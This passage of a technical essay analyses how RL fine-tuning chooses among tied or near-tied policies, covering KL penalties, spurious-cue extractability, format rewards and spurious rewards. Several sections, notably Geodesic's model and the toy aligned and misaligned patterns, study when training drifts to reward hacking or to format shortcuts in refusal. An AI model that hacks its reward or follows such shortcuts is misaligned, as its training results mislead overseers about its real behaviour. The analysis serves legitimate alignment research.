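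Sampling can also remove an option almost entirely. Lochab and colleagues note that an option with a probability well below 1/K seldom appears in a group of K responses, so training seldom reinforces it. They call this loss irreversible, which is too strong for a habit that many prompts share. An option with a probability of 1% has about an 8% chance of appearing among eight responses to one prompt, but about a 92% chance of appearing at least once among the 256 responses to a batch of 32 such prompts. A rare response format that works on many prompts therefore has more opportunities to recover than a rare solution to a single problem.

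### When the better option starts behind

Exact ties in reward are a special case, since a format shortcut may earn slightly more or less than the intended rule. Geodesic modelled a choice between completing a task faithfully, reward hacking, and a third action that fails. The hypothetical model can complete 80% of tasks faithfully, while the hack always works, so faithful completion earns an average reward of 0.8 and hacking earns 1.0.

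When faithful work and hacking started out equally likely, the exact gradient led to hacking. When hacking started out rare, the policy learned faithful work first and moved to hacking only later. The logit equation explains this delay. If the starting probabilities are 0.09 for faithful work, 0.01 for hacking and 0.90 for failure, the average reward is 0.082. The faithful logit then rises at 0.09 × 0.718 ≈ 0.065 and the hacking logit at 0.01 × 0.918 ≈ 0.009. The faithful logit rises faster, despite hacking's larger advantage, because faithful work is sampled nine times as often.

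Once failures have almost disappeared, the average reward is close to 0.8, so faithful work has almost no advantage and hacking has an advantage of nearly 0.2. If h is the probability of hacking, the log-odds of hacking against faithful work grow at a rate of 0.4h(1 − h). While h is small, hacking takes roughly 2.5/h to take over, so if it is ten times rarer at the start of this phase, the delay is about ten times longer. With exact gradients, hacking always takes over eventually because it has the highest reward (Proposition 2.1).

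Policy gradient training can favour a worse action for thousands of iterations before it moves to the best one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions, the first of which is the best. When their starting probabilities were 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy came close to always choosing the best action within 100 iterations. When the first two probabilities were swapped, the policy came to favour a worse action and took more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it. A developer who stopped this second run after 1,000 iterations would have seen a stable preference for the worse action and could easily have mistaken it for the final result.

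Random sampling makes the delay less dependable. In Geodesic's small-batch simulations, some starting points occasionally led to hacking, even though they avoided it under the exact gradient over the same amount of training. A few early samples of the hack were enough to cause this.

A KL penalty protects less against hacking when hacking earns more reward than faithful work than when the two are exactly tied. With β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, a reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies the probability of hacking relative to faithful work by exp(0.2/0.04) ≈ 148. Even if faithful work were 99 times as likely as hacking in the reference model, hacking would be about 1.5 times as likely as faithful work at the optimum.

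### Does reinforcement learning stay close to its starting point?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose a more general rule in *RL's Razor*. They argue that, of all the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own responses leads to the one closest to the starting model in KL divergence. They say this requires no explicit penalty, because training can only reinforce responses the model already produces.

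Their main experiments trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either supervised examples or GRPO without a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning left performance on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged as the model improved on the new task. When supervised training reached similar performance on the new task, the model lost more of its earlier abilities.

To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions. One reinforced correct responses sampled from the model, without penalising mistakes, and it behaved much like GRPO. Another used fixed examples of good and bad answers, and it behaved like supervised training. Learning from the model's own samples therefore seems to matter more than learning from mistakes.

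They also built a small task in which several answers always earned the same reward. A network saw a handwritten digit and was rewarded for naming any digit of the same parity, so 2, 4 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 6. The trained network's KL divergence from the starting network, measured on this task, predicted how much it forgot about a separate task of classifying clothes. A fitted curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models. Supervised training on labels from the fully accurate policy closest to the starting network caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so reinforcement learning had stayed near its starting point without finding the nearest solution.

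The theory behind the rule appears to conflict with Proposition 2.1. If the reward is either 0 or 1, the closest policy that always succeeds is the starting policy with its failures removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. In the worked example, this policy gives the three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the ratio between the first two is still 1.5. Shenfeld and colleagues state that policy-gradient training converges to this policy, but under the softmax equations it converges to choosing only option 1.

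The difference comes from the step size. In each round of training, their proof discards the unrewarded responses, then fits the policy to the rest as closely as possible before sampling again. The fit must be exact each time, or the errors must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. An exact fit preserves the ratio between the probabilities of options 1 and 2. Ordinary training takes only a small gradient step towards the fit before sampling again, and each step favours the more likely option.

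The two results are closer than the ratios suggest. The KL divergence from the starting policy is 2.30 for the mixture of 0.6 and 0.4, 2.81 for option 1 alone and 3.22 for option 2 alone. Training can therefore end fairly close to the nearest solution and still lose one of two equally good options. In both accounts, the starting probabilities favour option 1. The experiments support a tendency to stay near the starting model, at least for models of moderate size, but they don't show that training preserves the balance between tied policies.

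### Policies that give identical responses in training

Closeness to the starting model doesn't distinguish some of the policies that matter most for format shortcuts. A policy that does the task in every format and one that does it only in the trained formats may respond identically to training prompts. Their KL divergence from the starting model on those prompts is then the same, so neither a KL penalty nor the rule of Shenfeld and colleagues favours one over the other.

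Geodesic's post includes a toy version of this situation. The model chooses among three internal patterns of behaviour, one ineffective, one aligned and one misaligned. The aligned and misaligned patterns succeed equally often in training but behave differently outside it. Geodesic trained the model from three mixtures of these patterns that started with the same success rate. The runs had indistinguishable success rates during training, but only the one that began with more of the aligned pattern behaved well outside the training distribution.

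The equations for fixed options apply here too, with each pattern's average training reward in place of rᵢ. They show that a KL penalty no longer preserves the starting ratio. Two patterns with identical training responses receive the same reward and the same penalty, so the likelier one's probability still rises relative to the other's until the penalised objective stops improving. The penalty preserved the ratio of 1.5 in the earlier example because options 1 and 2 were different responses, and the penalty could affect their probabilities separately.

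### What the toy model leaves out

A language model doesn't have a separate logit for each policy. Its policies share parameters, so training can produce behaviour that none of the original policies showed. Algorithms such as GRPO also clip large updates, which introduces another bias. Geodesic presents its simulations as aids to intuition, not as proof that language models behave the same way.

Even modest parameter sharing between options can prevent training from reaching the best one. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) studies options whose logits are weighted sums of a few common parameters. It constructs a case in which every update from certain starting points makes the best option less likely relative to a worse one, so training never reaches the best option. Proposition 2.1 shows that this can't happen when the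 options have separate logits.

The equations also contain no term for simplicity. They depend only on probabilities and rewards, so swapping the labels "follows the danger" and "follows the layout" would leave them unchanged. If the intended rule started at 0.06 and the format shortcut at 0.04, the intended rule would win, however complicated it was. A simple rule has an advantage only if the model is more likely to follow it from the start or the shared parameters make it easier to learn.

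## Why the cue that is easier to detect tends to win

When two rules use the same parameters, the network tends to learn the one that relies on the feature it detects more easily. Researchers usually call this a bias towards simple solutions, but they use "simple" in several senses, and a rule that is simple in one sense can be complicated in another.

### What "simple" can mean

| Meaning | What it describes | Measure |
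|---|---|---|
| Short description | A rule | Length of the shortest program that carries out the rule |
| High extractability | A feature, for a given model | Description length of a probe trained to find the feature |
| Large volume | A solution in a given network | How much of the space of parameter settings comes close to the same reward |
| Short output | A response | Number of tokens |
| High starting probability | A behaviour of a given model | How often the model shows it before reinforcement learning |

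A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations and predicts whether the input has some feature. Its accuracy alone can be misleading, because a probe with enough training data may detect a feature that the activations encode only weakly. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed counting the bits needed to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. This count reflects both the probe's accuracy and how much effort it takes to reach that accuracy.

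One way to compute it is to send the labels in batches and retrain the probe after each batch. A label takes −log₂ q bits to send, where q is the probability the probe gave it. If two labels are equally common, each label takes one bit when the probe is guessing and almost none when it predicts correctly and confidently. With 1,000 labels, the total is about 1,000 bits for a feature the probe never learns and about 100 bits for one it masters after 100 labels.

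A property's description length can be a poor guide to its extractability. One line of code can test whether a text has an even number of spaces, but the small language model GPT-2 barely represents this property. Conversely, nobody can write a short program that recognises dangerous requests, yet a language model may detect many of them easily after reading enough text.

The other meanings of "simple" can also differ from one another. A model may detect a header perfectly but have no habit that depends on it, so extractability does not guarantee a high starting probability. Output length is also distinct from rule complexity, since a complicated rule can trigger a short refusal and the short rule "show every step" produces long outputs. Experiments that let a model choose among response formats bear more directly on output length. Volume is a property of a particular parameter setting, so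 two networks that behave identically can have different volumes.

### A linear example

The following calculation is an original illustration, not a published result. It shows how ease of detection can break a tie.

Let the format cue s be +1 for a tool layout and −1 for a chat layout, and let the intended feature t be +1 for a harmless request and −1 for a dangerous one. In training, s and t always agree. The model either carries out the request or refuses, and the logit for carrying it out is

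z = 2as + bt.

The weights a and b start at zero. The factors 2 and 1 reflect how strongly the model's activations represent the two features. The reward is 1 for carrying out a harmless request or refusing a dangerous one, and 0 otherwise.

Because s = t throughout training, the model gives the correct response with probability σ(m) on every prompt, where m = 2a + b and σ is the logistic function. The expected reward is therefore J = σ(m), and its slopes are

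∂J/∂a = 2σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) and ∂J/∂b = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)).

Gradient ascent raises a twice as fast as b, so a = 2b throughout training. The format cue contributes 2a = 4b to the logit and the intended feature contributes b. The ratio is 4 to 1 because the format cue's greater strength both makes its weight grow faster and makes each unit of that weight move the logit further.

When m reaches 4, the model earns the reward 98.2% of the time. The format contributes 3.2 of that 4 and the danger contributes 0.8. If a dangerous request arrives in a tool layout, the logit is 3.2 − 0.8 = 2.4, and the model has a 91.7% chance of carrying out the request. Without the format cue, the intended feature, danger, would have had to contribute all 4. The cue removed most of the pressure to learn that feature, an effect called gradient starvation.

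A strong enough starting habit can outweigh extractability and reverse this outcome. Suppose b starts at 3, so the model already responds correctly to 95.3% of training prompts based on whether the request is dangerous. Training only has to add 1 to m, of which 0.8 goes to the format and 0.2 to the intended feature. The format ends up contributing 0.8 and the intended feature 3.2, so the model refuses the dangerous request in the tool layout with a probability of 91.7%.

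Counterexamples help, but slowly. If s and t disagree on 2% of the training prompts and the reward follows t, the objective becomes

J = 0.98σ(2a + b) + 0.02σ(b − 2a).

In a numerical solution of the equations starting from zero, the format's contribution rises to about 5.3 before it starts to fall, and by then the intended feature contributes about 2.0. At that point, the policy still follows the format on 96% of the counterexamples. Exact gradient ascent would eventually make the intended feature dominate, but that feature's contribution is growing at about 0.6% of its initial rate. The model rarely samples the correct response to a counterexample, so it rarely receives the reward that would correct it. Supervised training, which directly raises the log-probability of the correct response, would give a gradient about 28 times as large on each counterexample at the same point.

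Small agents show a similar effect. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, 96 of them on two different goals in succession. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, mostly pairs it had never had to choose between. The agents' choices depended more on shape than on colour. If the second goal shared a feature with the first, the agents valued its new feature much less than they would have without the overlap. Brown and Young connect this to gradient starvation.

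In the maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, by contrast, the agent followed colour rather than shape. The feature that is easier for a network to detect evidently depends on the network and the images, and a person looking at the task may guess wrong.

### The experiment with GPT-2

Cruz, Pona and colleagues tested this idea on a language model in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023). They adapted a design that Lovering and colleagues used for supervised training in 2021. In the 2021 experiments, models tended to rely on easily extracted features even when these predicted the labels less well.

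GPT-2 had to continue film reviews, and a second network scored how positive the text was. GPT-2 earned reward for positive text if the prompt had a target feature, and for negative text if it did not. A spurious feature accompanied the target in most of the training data. In one task, the target was the word "film" instead of "movie" in the opening label, and the spurious feature was an "A" in front of it.

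Each prompt had both features, neither, only the target or only the spurious one. Cruz and colleagues trained GPT-2 with PPO on equal numbers of prompts with both features and with neither, plus a share p of counterexamples, which had only the spurious feature. They used prompts with only the target feature only for testing. Before training, they used probes to measure the description length of each feature. Relative extractability is the spurious feature's description length divided by the target's, so it is above 1 if the target is easier to detect.

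With no counterexamples, GPT-2 earned more reward on average on prompts with only one of the two features the easier the target was to detect relative to the spurious feature. GPT-2 tended to follow the target when it was easy to detect, but when it was hard, GPT-2 tended to follow the spurious feature and earned little reward on these prompts.

The next table gives the smallest share of counterexamples, among the five values tested, at which GPT-2 earned high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature:

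| Target feature | Spurious feature | Bits, target | Bits, spurious | Relative extractability | Share p needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces | 159 | 897 | 5.64 | 0 |
| "film", not "movie" | "A" at the start | 174 | 113 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" | 207 | 117 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Even number of spaces | Dash at the start | 907 | 171 | 0.19 | 0.5 |

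Harder targets needed more counterexamples, as the linear example would suggest. However, the order of the two middle tasks is not secure, because their relative extractabilities, 0.65 and 0.57, each have an uncertainty of about 0.05.

The value of 0.5 in the last row may reflect a policy of always writing negative text rather than an ability to count spaces. At that share, half of the training prompts have only the spurious feature and a quarter have neither, so this policy satisfies the rule on 75% of them. Cruz and colleagues saw reward on prompts with both features drop sharply in this task, and they suggest that GPT-2 had adopted such a policy.

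On prompts with only the target, more counterexamples helped in the rating task but not in most of the others. This is consistent with the training data, because every counterexample had the spurious feature without the target. Such counterexamples rule out a policy that follows the spurious feature alone, but a policy that writes positive text only when both features are present still fits the training data as well as the intended rule does.

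Cruz and colleagues found the same general pattern in a four-layer transformer that learned to write rising or falling sequences of digits. The spurious feature was a 2 in the prompt. When the target feature was a 1, which was about as easy to detect, the transformer earned more than 0.9 of the maximum reward with 10% counterexamples. When the target feature was a match between the first and last digits, the transformer did not earn high reward on prompts with only one of the features, given the same share of counterexamples. Results were similar for a larger version of GPT-2 and for a second task about toxic text, though the researchers reused the smaller model's description lengths for the larger one.

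The main experiments used the smallest GPT-2, which was already far behind the leading models in 2023, and tested only one target feature and one spurious feature at a time. The researchers also discarded runs that failed to earn high reward on prompts with neither feature, reasoning that training had not converged. This resembles normal practice, since developers rarely keep failed runs, but it means the results apply only to runs where training succeeded.

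Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning on a much larger language model. Related evidence comes from supervised work. *MultiContrievers* (2024) describes a study in which the extractability of gender in language models predicted gender bias in two tasks, including biography classification. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved the original internal features of Qwen models and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model better than supervised training did, given the same starting point and data. If reinforcement learning mostly reuses existing features, how extractable they are before training should matter, but this comparison did not test an intended feature against a spurious one.

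A cue's extractability also depends on the model. GPT-2 may detect a header far more easily than a dangerous request, while a much larger model may detect both easily. The header would then have little advantage, and the larger model's existing habits would matter more.

### Simplicity as volume

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) offer a theory that defines simplicity as volume in parameter space. They measure a policy by its regret G, the highest achievable expected reward minus the policy's expected reward. Policies that tie at full reward are all optimal, so they all have zero regret.

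Their measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient, λ. As ε approaches zero, the volume of nearby parameter settings with regret within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the regret near a solution is w₁² + w₂², both parameters must be close to zero and λ = 1. If it is w₁², only the first parameter must be close to zero and λ = 1/2. A solution with a lower λ is simpler in the sense that more nearby parameter settings work almost as well.

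Elliott and colleagues do not analyse gradient training itself. They study an idealised learner that assigns each parameter setting w a weight proportional to

exp(−n Gₙ(w)) φ(w),

where n is the number of episodes seen so far, Gₙ is the regret estimated from them and φ is a prior, the weighting before any data. The main theorem assumes that no possible episode earns more than the optimal average for its starting situation. This holds, for instance, when actions have predictable effects and the network can represent an optimal policy. Solutions that are only locally best need a further condition on the variance of the estimates.

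Under these assumptions, the total weight near a solution is exp(−Fₙ), where the free energy Fₙ is

Fₙ ≈ n Gₙ + λ log n.

The learner favours low free energy. A policy with higher regret can therefore win for a while if its λ is low enough. As n grows, the first term grows faster than the second, and the better policy takes over. The switch comes when

n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in regret).

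Suppose a format shortcut fails on 2% of training prompts and its λ is lower by 10. The right-hand side is then 10/0.02 = 500, which puts the switch at about 4,200 episodes. If the two policies earn exactly the same reward, there is no switch. The ratio of the simpler policy's weight to the other's grows roughly as n raised to the difference in λ, so a prior that favours the more complicated policy only delays the outcome. If λ differs by 1, about 1,000 episodes cancel a prior advantage of 1,000 to 1.

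The researchers tested the theory on a grid where a mouse looks for cheese. In 40% of the levels the cheese was in the top left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The agents typically began by moving up or left at random. They then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on a shortest path, and finally went straight to the cheese. Across 25 agents, the average estimate of λ was about 28, 126 and 329 in the three phases. Regret fell abruptly at each transition while λ rose, as the theory predicts. If training had stopped in the middle phase, an agent would have looked much like one that had learned the wrong goal.

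The estimates of λ also fell gradually during the final phase, although the behaviour hardly changed. Training apparently led to simpler representations of the same policy.

The theory explains why a developer might see a simple rule first and a more accurate one later. Applying it to language models is still conjecture, because Elliott and colleagues tested no language models and left open how closely gradient training follows the idealised learner. The gap between the two is especially wide for a model that starts reinforcement learning with strong habits, because the prior in the theory stops mattering as n grows, whereas in the equations for fixed options the starting probabilities decide which tied policy wins. Nobody has shown that, in a trained language model, following a header has a lower λ than recognising danger.

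*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes changing the training objective instead of relying on more episodes. Ordinary training barely penalises a policy that fails only in rare situations. Training that minimises the worst regret across all situations would reject such a policy, and the paper proves that an idealised version does. Practical versions were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes learned the wrong goal.

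### The manifold-collapse theory

*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents another theory, which deals with language models directly. In what they call "Reward-Induced Manifold Collapse", a model rewarded only for final answers comes to represent a shortcut and loses the underlying reasoning. They divide the input into a causal feature C that determines the right answer, a shortcut feature S, and noise.

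The theory rests on two assumptions. The "screening" assumption is that, once S is known, C gives no further information about the reward on the training distribution. The other is that S is much easier to learn than C, where the difficulty of a feature is the number of examples needed to learn it from a random starting point. Chen and colleagues conclude that training is biased towards an internal representation Z that depends almost entirely on S, so that

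I(Z; C | S) ≈ 0.

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, the amount that Z reveals about C beyond what S already reveals.

This is weaker than it may appear, because the equation holds by definition if Z is a function of S alone. The substantive claim is that training favours such a representation, and the proof bases this on the assumed difference in difficulty without deriving it from the training equations. When S and C always agree, as in the linear example, each makes the other redundant, so the screening assumption applies equally to both and only the assumed difference in difficulty favours S.

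Another theorem shows that more training data cannot bring the error of a model that uses only the shortcut below a fixed bound. If the shortcut still gives the right answer on a share η of problem types, and the average error on the other types is at least δ, then the model's error on a broad test is at least (1 − η)δ. The earlier count of tied policies led to the same conclusion about additional data.

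Chen and colleagues also argue that rewarding each step of the reasoning rules out shortcuts that cannot produce valid steps. This is plausible for mathematics, but rewarding steps may help less with a model that refuses because of a header, since there may be no intermediate step to mark as wrong.

They tested the theory on 472 mathematics problems in their original form and with altered rules, such as doing addition before multiplication. The shortcut was to apply the ordinary rules anyway. They compared training that rewarded the final answer with training that rewarded individual steps, and averaged the accuracy over five runs:

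| Model and reward | Ordinary rules | Altered rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, final answer | 68.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, each step | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, final answer | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, each step | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, final answer | 46.4% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, each step | 47.8% | 36.8% |

Models rewarded for the final answer often restated the new rule correctly, then calculated with the old one. Chen and colleagues also trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, using problems that changed what symbols meant, such as a plus sign standing for multiplication. After final-answer training, the probes could identify the written symbol almost perfectly but could barely identify the operation it stood for. After step-by-step training, the operation was much easier to detect in the deeper layers. The probing results come from one run per model.

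The accuracy results are good evidence that step-by-step rewards helped with altered rules, but weaker evidence for the theory of collapse, because the comparison has no scores for the models before this training and so can't show how much of the gap was already there. The models had already learned the ordinary order of operations in pre-training, and the experimenters did not correlate it with reward. Chen and colleagues treat it as requiring almost no learning for that reason, although their definition of difficulty starts from a random network. They also take the wider gap in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as a sign that larger models may memorise shortcuts better, but this model did better than the smaller one under the altered rules too.

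### When the intended rule is the simpler one

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their account weakens when the intended rule is comparatively simple or the spurious one is hard to learn. This was the case in Cruz and colleagues' dash task, where GPT-2 could easily detect the dash but could hardly detect the number of spaces. It followed the dash without a single counterexample, even on prompts that had only the dash. Swapping the strengths in the linear example also reverses the result, with the intended feature contributing 3.2 and the format 0.8.

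A bias towards simplicity can be useful in reinforcement learning for the same reason. In *SimBa* (2024), Lee, Hwang and colleagues designed a network for control tasks such as moving a simulated humanoid. They used another definition of simplicity, under which a network is simpler if its outputs vary more smoothly with its inputs before training. Their design scored higher on this measure than a standard network, and its performance improved as they added parameters, while the standard network's got worse. The networks were not language models, and the tasks did not test for shortcuts.

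Variety in the training formats can also make the intended rule easier to learn than the shortcut, even if format still predicts reward perfectly. Suppose k pairs of layouts replace the single cue in the linear example, and each pair has one layout for harmless requests and one for dangerous ones. If the prompts are divided equally among the pairs, only 1/k of them train each pair's weight, while every prompt trains the weight on danger. The layout then contributes 4/k times as much as the intended feature, so the two contribute equally with four pairs, and the intended feature contributes five times as much with 20. With 20 pairs, when the model earns 98.2% of the reward, it has about a 93.5% probability of refusing a dangerous request in a layout previously used only for harmless ones.

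This calculation assumes that the layouts share no feature that the model can detect. If every harmless layout contains the same tool marker, that marker remains a single strong cue, and the ratio returns to 4 to 1 however many layouts the developers write.

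## Experiments in which several response formats are rewarded

In most of the experiments so far, the cue was in the prompt. Researchers can also reward several response formats at once and see which one training favours. Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this with six language models in *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance* and concluded that reinforcement learning has an intrinsic bias towards the simplest rewarded format. But the model often already produces simple formats frequently, which would give them an advantage even if simplicity itself had no effect.

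### Making the thinking optional

Developers of reasoning models often reward a fixed layout, with reasoning between "think" tags followed by a result between "answer" tags. Sanyal and colleagues compared this strict reward with a composite reward that also accepted several alternating think and answer blocks, or an answer block alone. Their models had 4 to 12 billion parameters and came from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Ministral and Yi families. The tasks covered mathematics, programming and logic, and the algorithms were REINFORCE++ and two relatives of GRPO (DAPO and Dr. GRPO).

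They report that by the end of every run with the composite reward, the model wrote only the answer block. The strict reward gave higher accuracy than the composite one in 21 of 24 comparisons across six models and four tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Gemma-3 12B reached 94.6% with the strict reward and 86.4% with the composite one. The smallest model, Gemma-3 4B, scored slightly higher with the composite reward (73.1%) than with the strict one (72.4%).

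It is unclear how many runs the study included. Sanyal and colleagues put a typical run at 7.5 GPU-hours and the whole study at about 200, enough for about 27 typical runs, but the accuracy comparison alone has 48 combinations of model, task and reward. They also give no error bars for the accuracies, so the 0.7-point difference for Gemma-3 4B means little.

An output with only an answer block can still contain reasoning. In two of the three sample outputs under the composite reward, the model dropped a pair of tags but kept at least some of the reasoning, working through the problem inside the answer tags. The third output gives just a number.

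Two accepted formats also earned the same average reward only if the model was equally accurate in both. A response scored 3 points for an accepted format and −4 for any other, plus 3 points for a correct answer or −5 for a wrong or unreadable one, so a correct answer added 8 points relative to a wrong one. If Gemma-3 12B had kept thinking first and matched its accuracy under the strict reward, it would have earned 8 × (0.946 − 0.864) ≈ 0.66 points more per response on GSM8K than it did with the answer block alone. By this estimate, training settled on a policy with lower reward, as policy gradients can do for a long time when the better option starts out rare. For Gemma-3 4B, the same calculation favours the answer block by 0.06 points per response.

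### Nested formats

A second experiment used three formats of increasing complexity. The easy one required a final answer in a box, the medium one required the box inside answer tags, and the hard one required a think block followed by an answer block with a box. A response in the hard format also satisfied the other two.

Sanyal and colleagues gave each requirement the same reward and describe the incentives as flat. However, they added the rewards together, so the hard format earned all three. In a further version, the requirements were worth 1, 2 and 4 points. The next table adds up the format rewards, assuming that an unmet requirement cost 4 points in both versions and that each reward in the equal version was 1 point:

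| Response | Equal rewards | Graded rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No box | −12 | −12 |
| Box only | −7 | −7 |
| Box inside an answer block | −2 | −1 |
| Think block, then answer block with box | 3 | 7 |

In both versions the hard format earned the most by a wide margin, so neither tested how training breaks a tie. Under the "4x" reward for complexity, meeting the last requirement raised the score by only 1.6 times as much as meeting the first. Policy gradients respond to differences in reward, and because of the penalty, meeting the three requirements raised the score by 5, 6 and 8 points respectively.

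With equal rewards, the models learned the easy format within about 200 to 300 steps, then the medium one, then the hard one. This order follows partly from the definitions, since every response that meets the hard requirement also meets the easier ones. The success rate for the hard format therefore can't exceed the rates for the other two. The delay between the curves is an empirical finding, but a model that often boxed its answers and rarely used the tags would show the same delay.

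Sanyal and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how this experiment ended. In the introduction, they write that the models never learned the hard format. In the results, its reward starts to climb after the models have made substantial progress on the medium format, which means they learned the hard format last. The accounts of the graded version conflict in the same way. According to the abstract, the collapse to a simple format persists even when the full format has up to four times the reward weight, but in the results the rewards for the medium and hard formats rise almost together after the first 150 to 200 steps. The results describe the plotted curves, and they support slow learning of the complex format better than a failure to learn it.

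### Formats that exclude one another

The last of the four designs comes closest to giving the model a choice between equally rewarded formats. Sanyal and colleagues rewrote the three formats so that a response could match only one, and gave each the same reward. In every run they report, the model converged on the easy format, while the rewards for the other two stayed at their initial level.

This is weaker evidence for a preference than it looks, even though the system prompt in this test asked the model to think first and then answer. The easy format accepted any text that ended in a boxed answer, including a page of careful reasoning. The hard format was stricter than its description suggests. As printed, its pattern allows no space or line break between the think block and the answer block, so a model that followed the prompt but started the answer on a new line would not have received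 the hard format's reward. The strict reward in the first experiment allowed such a gap.

It is also unclear whether the reward in this test included correctness. The appendix first describes all the experiments as combining a correctness reward with format rewards, but then defines the total reward for this test as the format reward alone. If correctness was included, the three formats would have earned the same reward only if the model was equally accurate in each.

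### Were the easy formats simply likelier?

Sanyal and colleagues did not report how often the models produced each format before training, although their conclusion depends most on that measurement. A format with more required parts will usually start out rarer. Suppose a model produces each required element, a box or a single tag, 30% of the time and independently of the others. It would produce the box in 30% of responses, the box with both answer tags in 2.7%, and all five elements in about 0.24%. The GRPO-style runs sampled five responses per prompt, so the full format would appear at least once for about 1.2% of prompts. Training cannot reinforce a format that the model never produces, and the flat curves in the exclusive test are what one would expect if the medium and hard formats hardly ever appeared.

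The prompt for the first three designs may also have favoured the answer block, although Sanyal and colleagues call it neutral. It allowed the model to think if it was "not comfortable answering the question". A model that follows this instruction and is confident of its answer will skip the think block even before any reward is given.

A better test would first make the complex format more likely than the simple one, for instance by briefly training the model on examples of it, and then reward both formats equally. If training still ended in the simple format, simplicity would have an effect beyond that of starting probability. The existing results show that training often ends in a simple format, but not whether it would do so from a different starting point.

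### The effect of the KL penalty

Sanyal and colleagues argue against the explanation from starting probabilities. They repeated the free-choice experiment with KL penalties of β = 0.1 and β = 0.3. With the weaker penalty, the model moved further from its starting point, earned more reward and wrote shorter responses than with the stronger one. In another run, the KL divergence rose sharply around step 600, just before the reward increased and the responses became shorter. They conclude that the shortcut requires a large departure from the model's earlier behaviour.

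This result is consistent with Shenfeld and colleagues' argument that reinforcement learning finds a solution close to the starting model. Their rule compares policies that solve the task, and here the run that stayed closer had not reached the same reward. A counterexample would need a think-first policy that earned as much reward as the answer-only policy and was closer to the starting model. Sanyal and colleagues did not measure the distance to such a policy.

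The comparison may also have stopped too early. The average rewards in its plots lie between about −8 and −4. Under the scoring in the appendix, a model that always used an accepted format would average at least −2 even if every answer were wrong, so neither run had finished learning to use an accepted format. The stronger penalty, 0.3, probably slowed this learning but would not prevent it in the long run. At the penalised optimum, a format reward 7 points higher multiplies a response's relative probability by exp(7/0.3), which is more than ten billion.

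These plots also give a rough indication of the starting probabilities. An average near −8 is possible only if at most one response in seven has any accepted format. The rewarded behaviour was therefore rare early on, when small differences in starting probability matter most. It is unknown how the accepted responses were divided between the two layouts.

The size of the KL divergence would help estimate how likely the format was before training, but its unit is unclear. The plotted values do not go much above 0.1. If this is the divergence for a whole response, a format that the model now always uses must have had a starting probability of at least exp(−0.1), or about 90%. The model would then have already been using the shortcut most of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the low early rewards. If it is an average per token, as in many training programs, a 400-token response could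 have a total divergence of 40, which would put no useful lower limit on the starting probability.

### A likely format that is not simple

A study of mathematical reasoning offers a case in which the favoured format was common but not minimal. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and no KL penalty. They kept everything else the same but changed which responses earned the reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard benchmark. Its accuracy then rose as follows:

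| Reward | Responses that earn it | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| True | Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Incorrect | Answers that match a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Random | A random half of all responses | 21.4 |
| Format | Any response with a non-empty box | 13.8 |

The wrong labels were the model's own most common answers to questions it tended to get wrong. Shao and colleagues suggest that many were close to correct, so matching them still required mostly sound reasoning. This explanation does not apply to random rewards, which carry no information about the response.

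They found part of the explanation in the format of the solutions. Before training, 65% of the model's responses contained Python code, although the model couldn't run it and made up the output. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. All the flawed rewards made code more common, and with random rewards the share of responses containing it reached 95.6%. The format that spread was already the model's usual one, though writing code and making up its output is not the simplest way to answer a mathematics question.

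To test whether the code mattered, Shao and colleagues made the model begin each response with a sentence saying it would use Python. This alone raised its accuracy to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. They also changed the format reward so that only responses without Python could earn it, and the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B disappeared. But with the incorrect labels, excluding Python made no difference on MATH-500, and it reduced the gain on harder problems without eliminating it.

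The increase in code responses explains only part of the gain from random rewards. If the accuracy of each style had stayed constant, raising the share of code responses from 65% to 95.6% would have added about 10 points, less than half of that gain. Shao and colleagues mention less repetitive writing as another habit that training can strengthen. The model's starting score was also unusually sensitive to the prompt. Even meaningless placeholder text could raise it substantially, so some of the gain may come from overcoming an unfavourable prompt.

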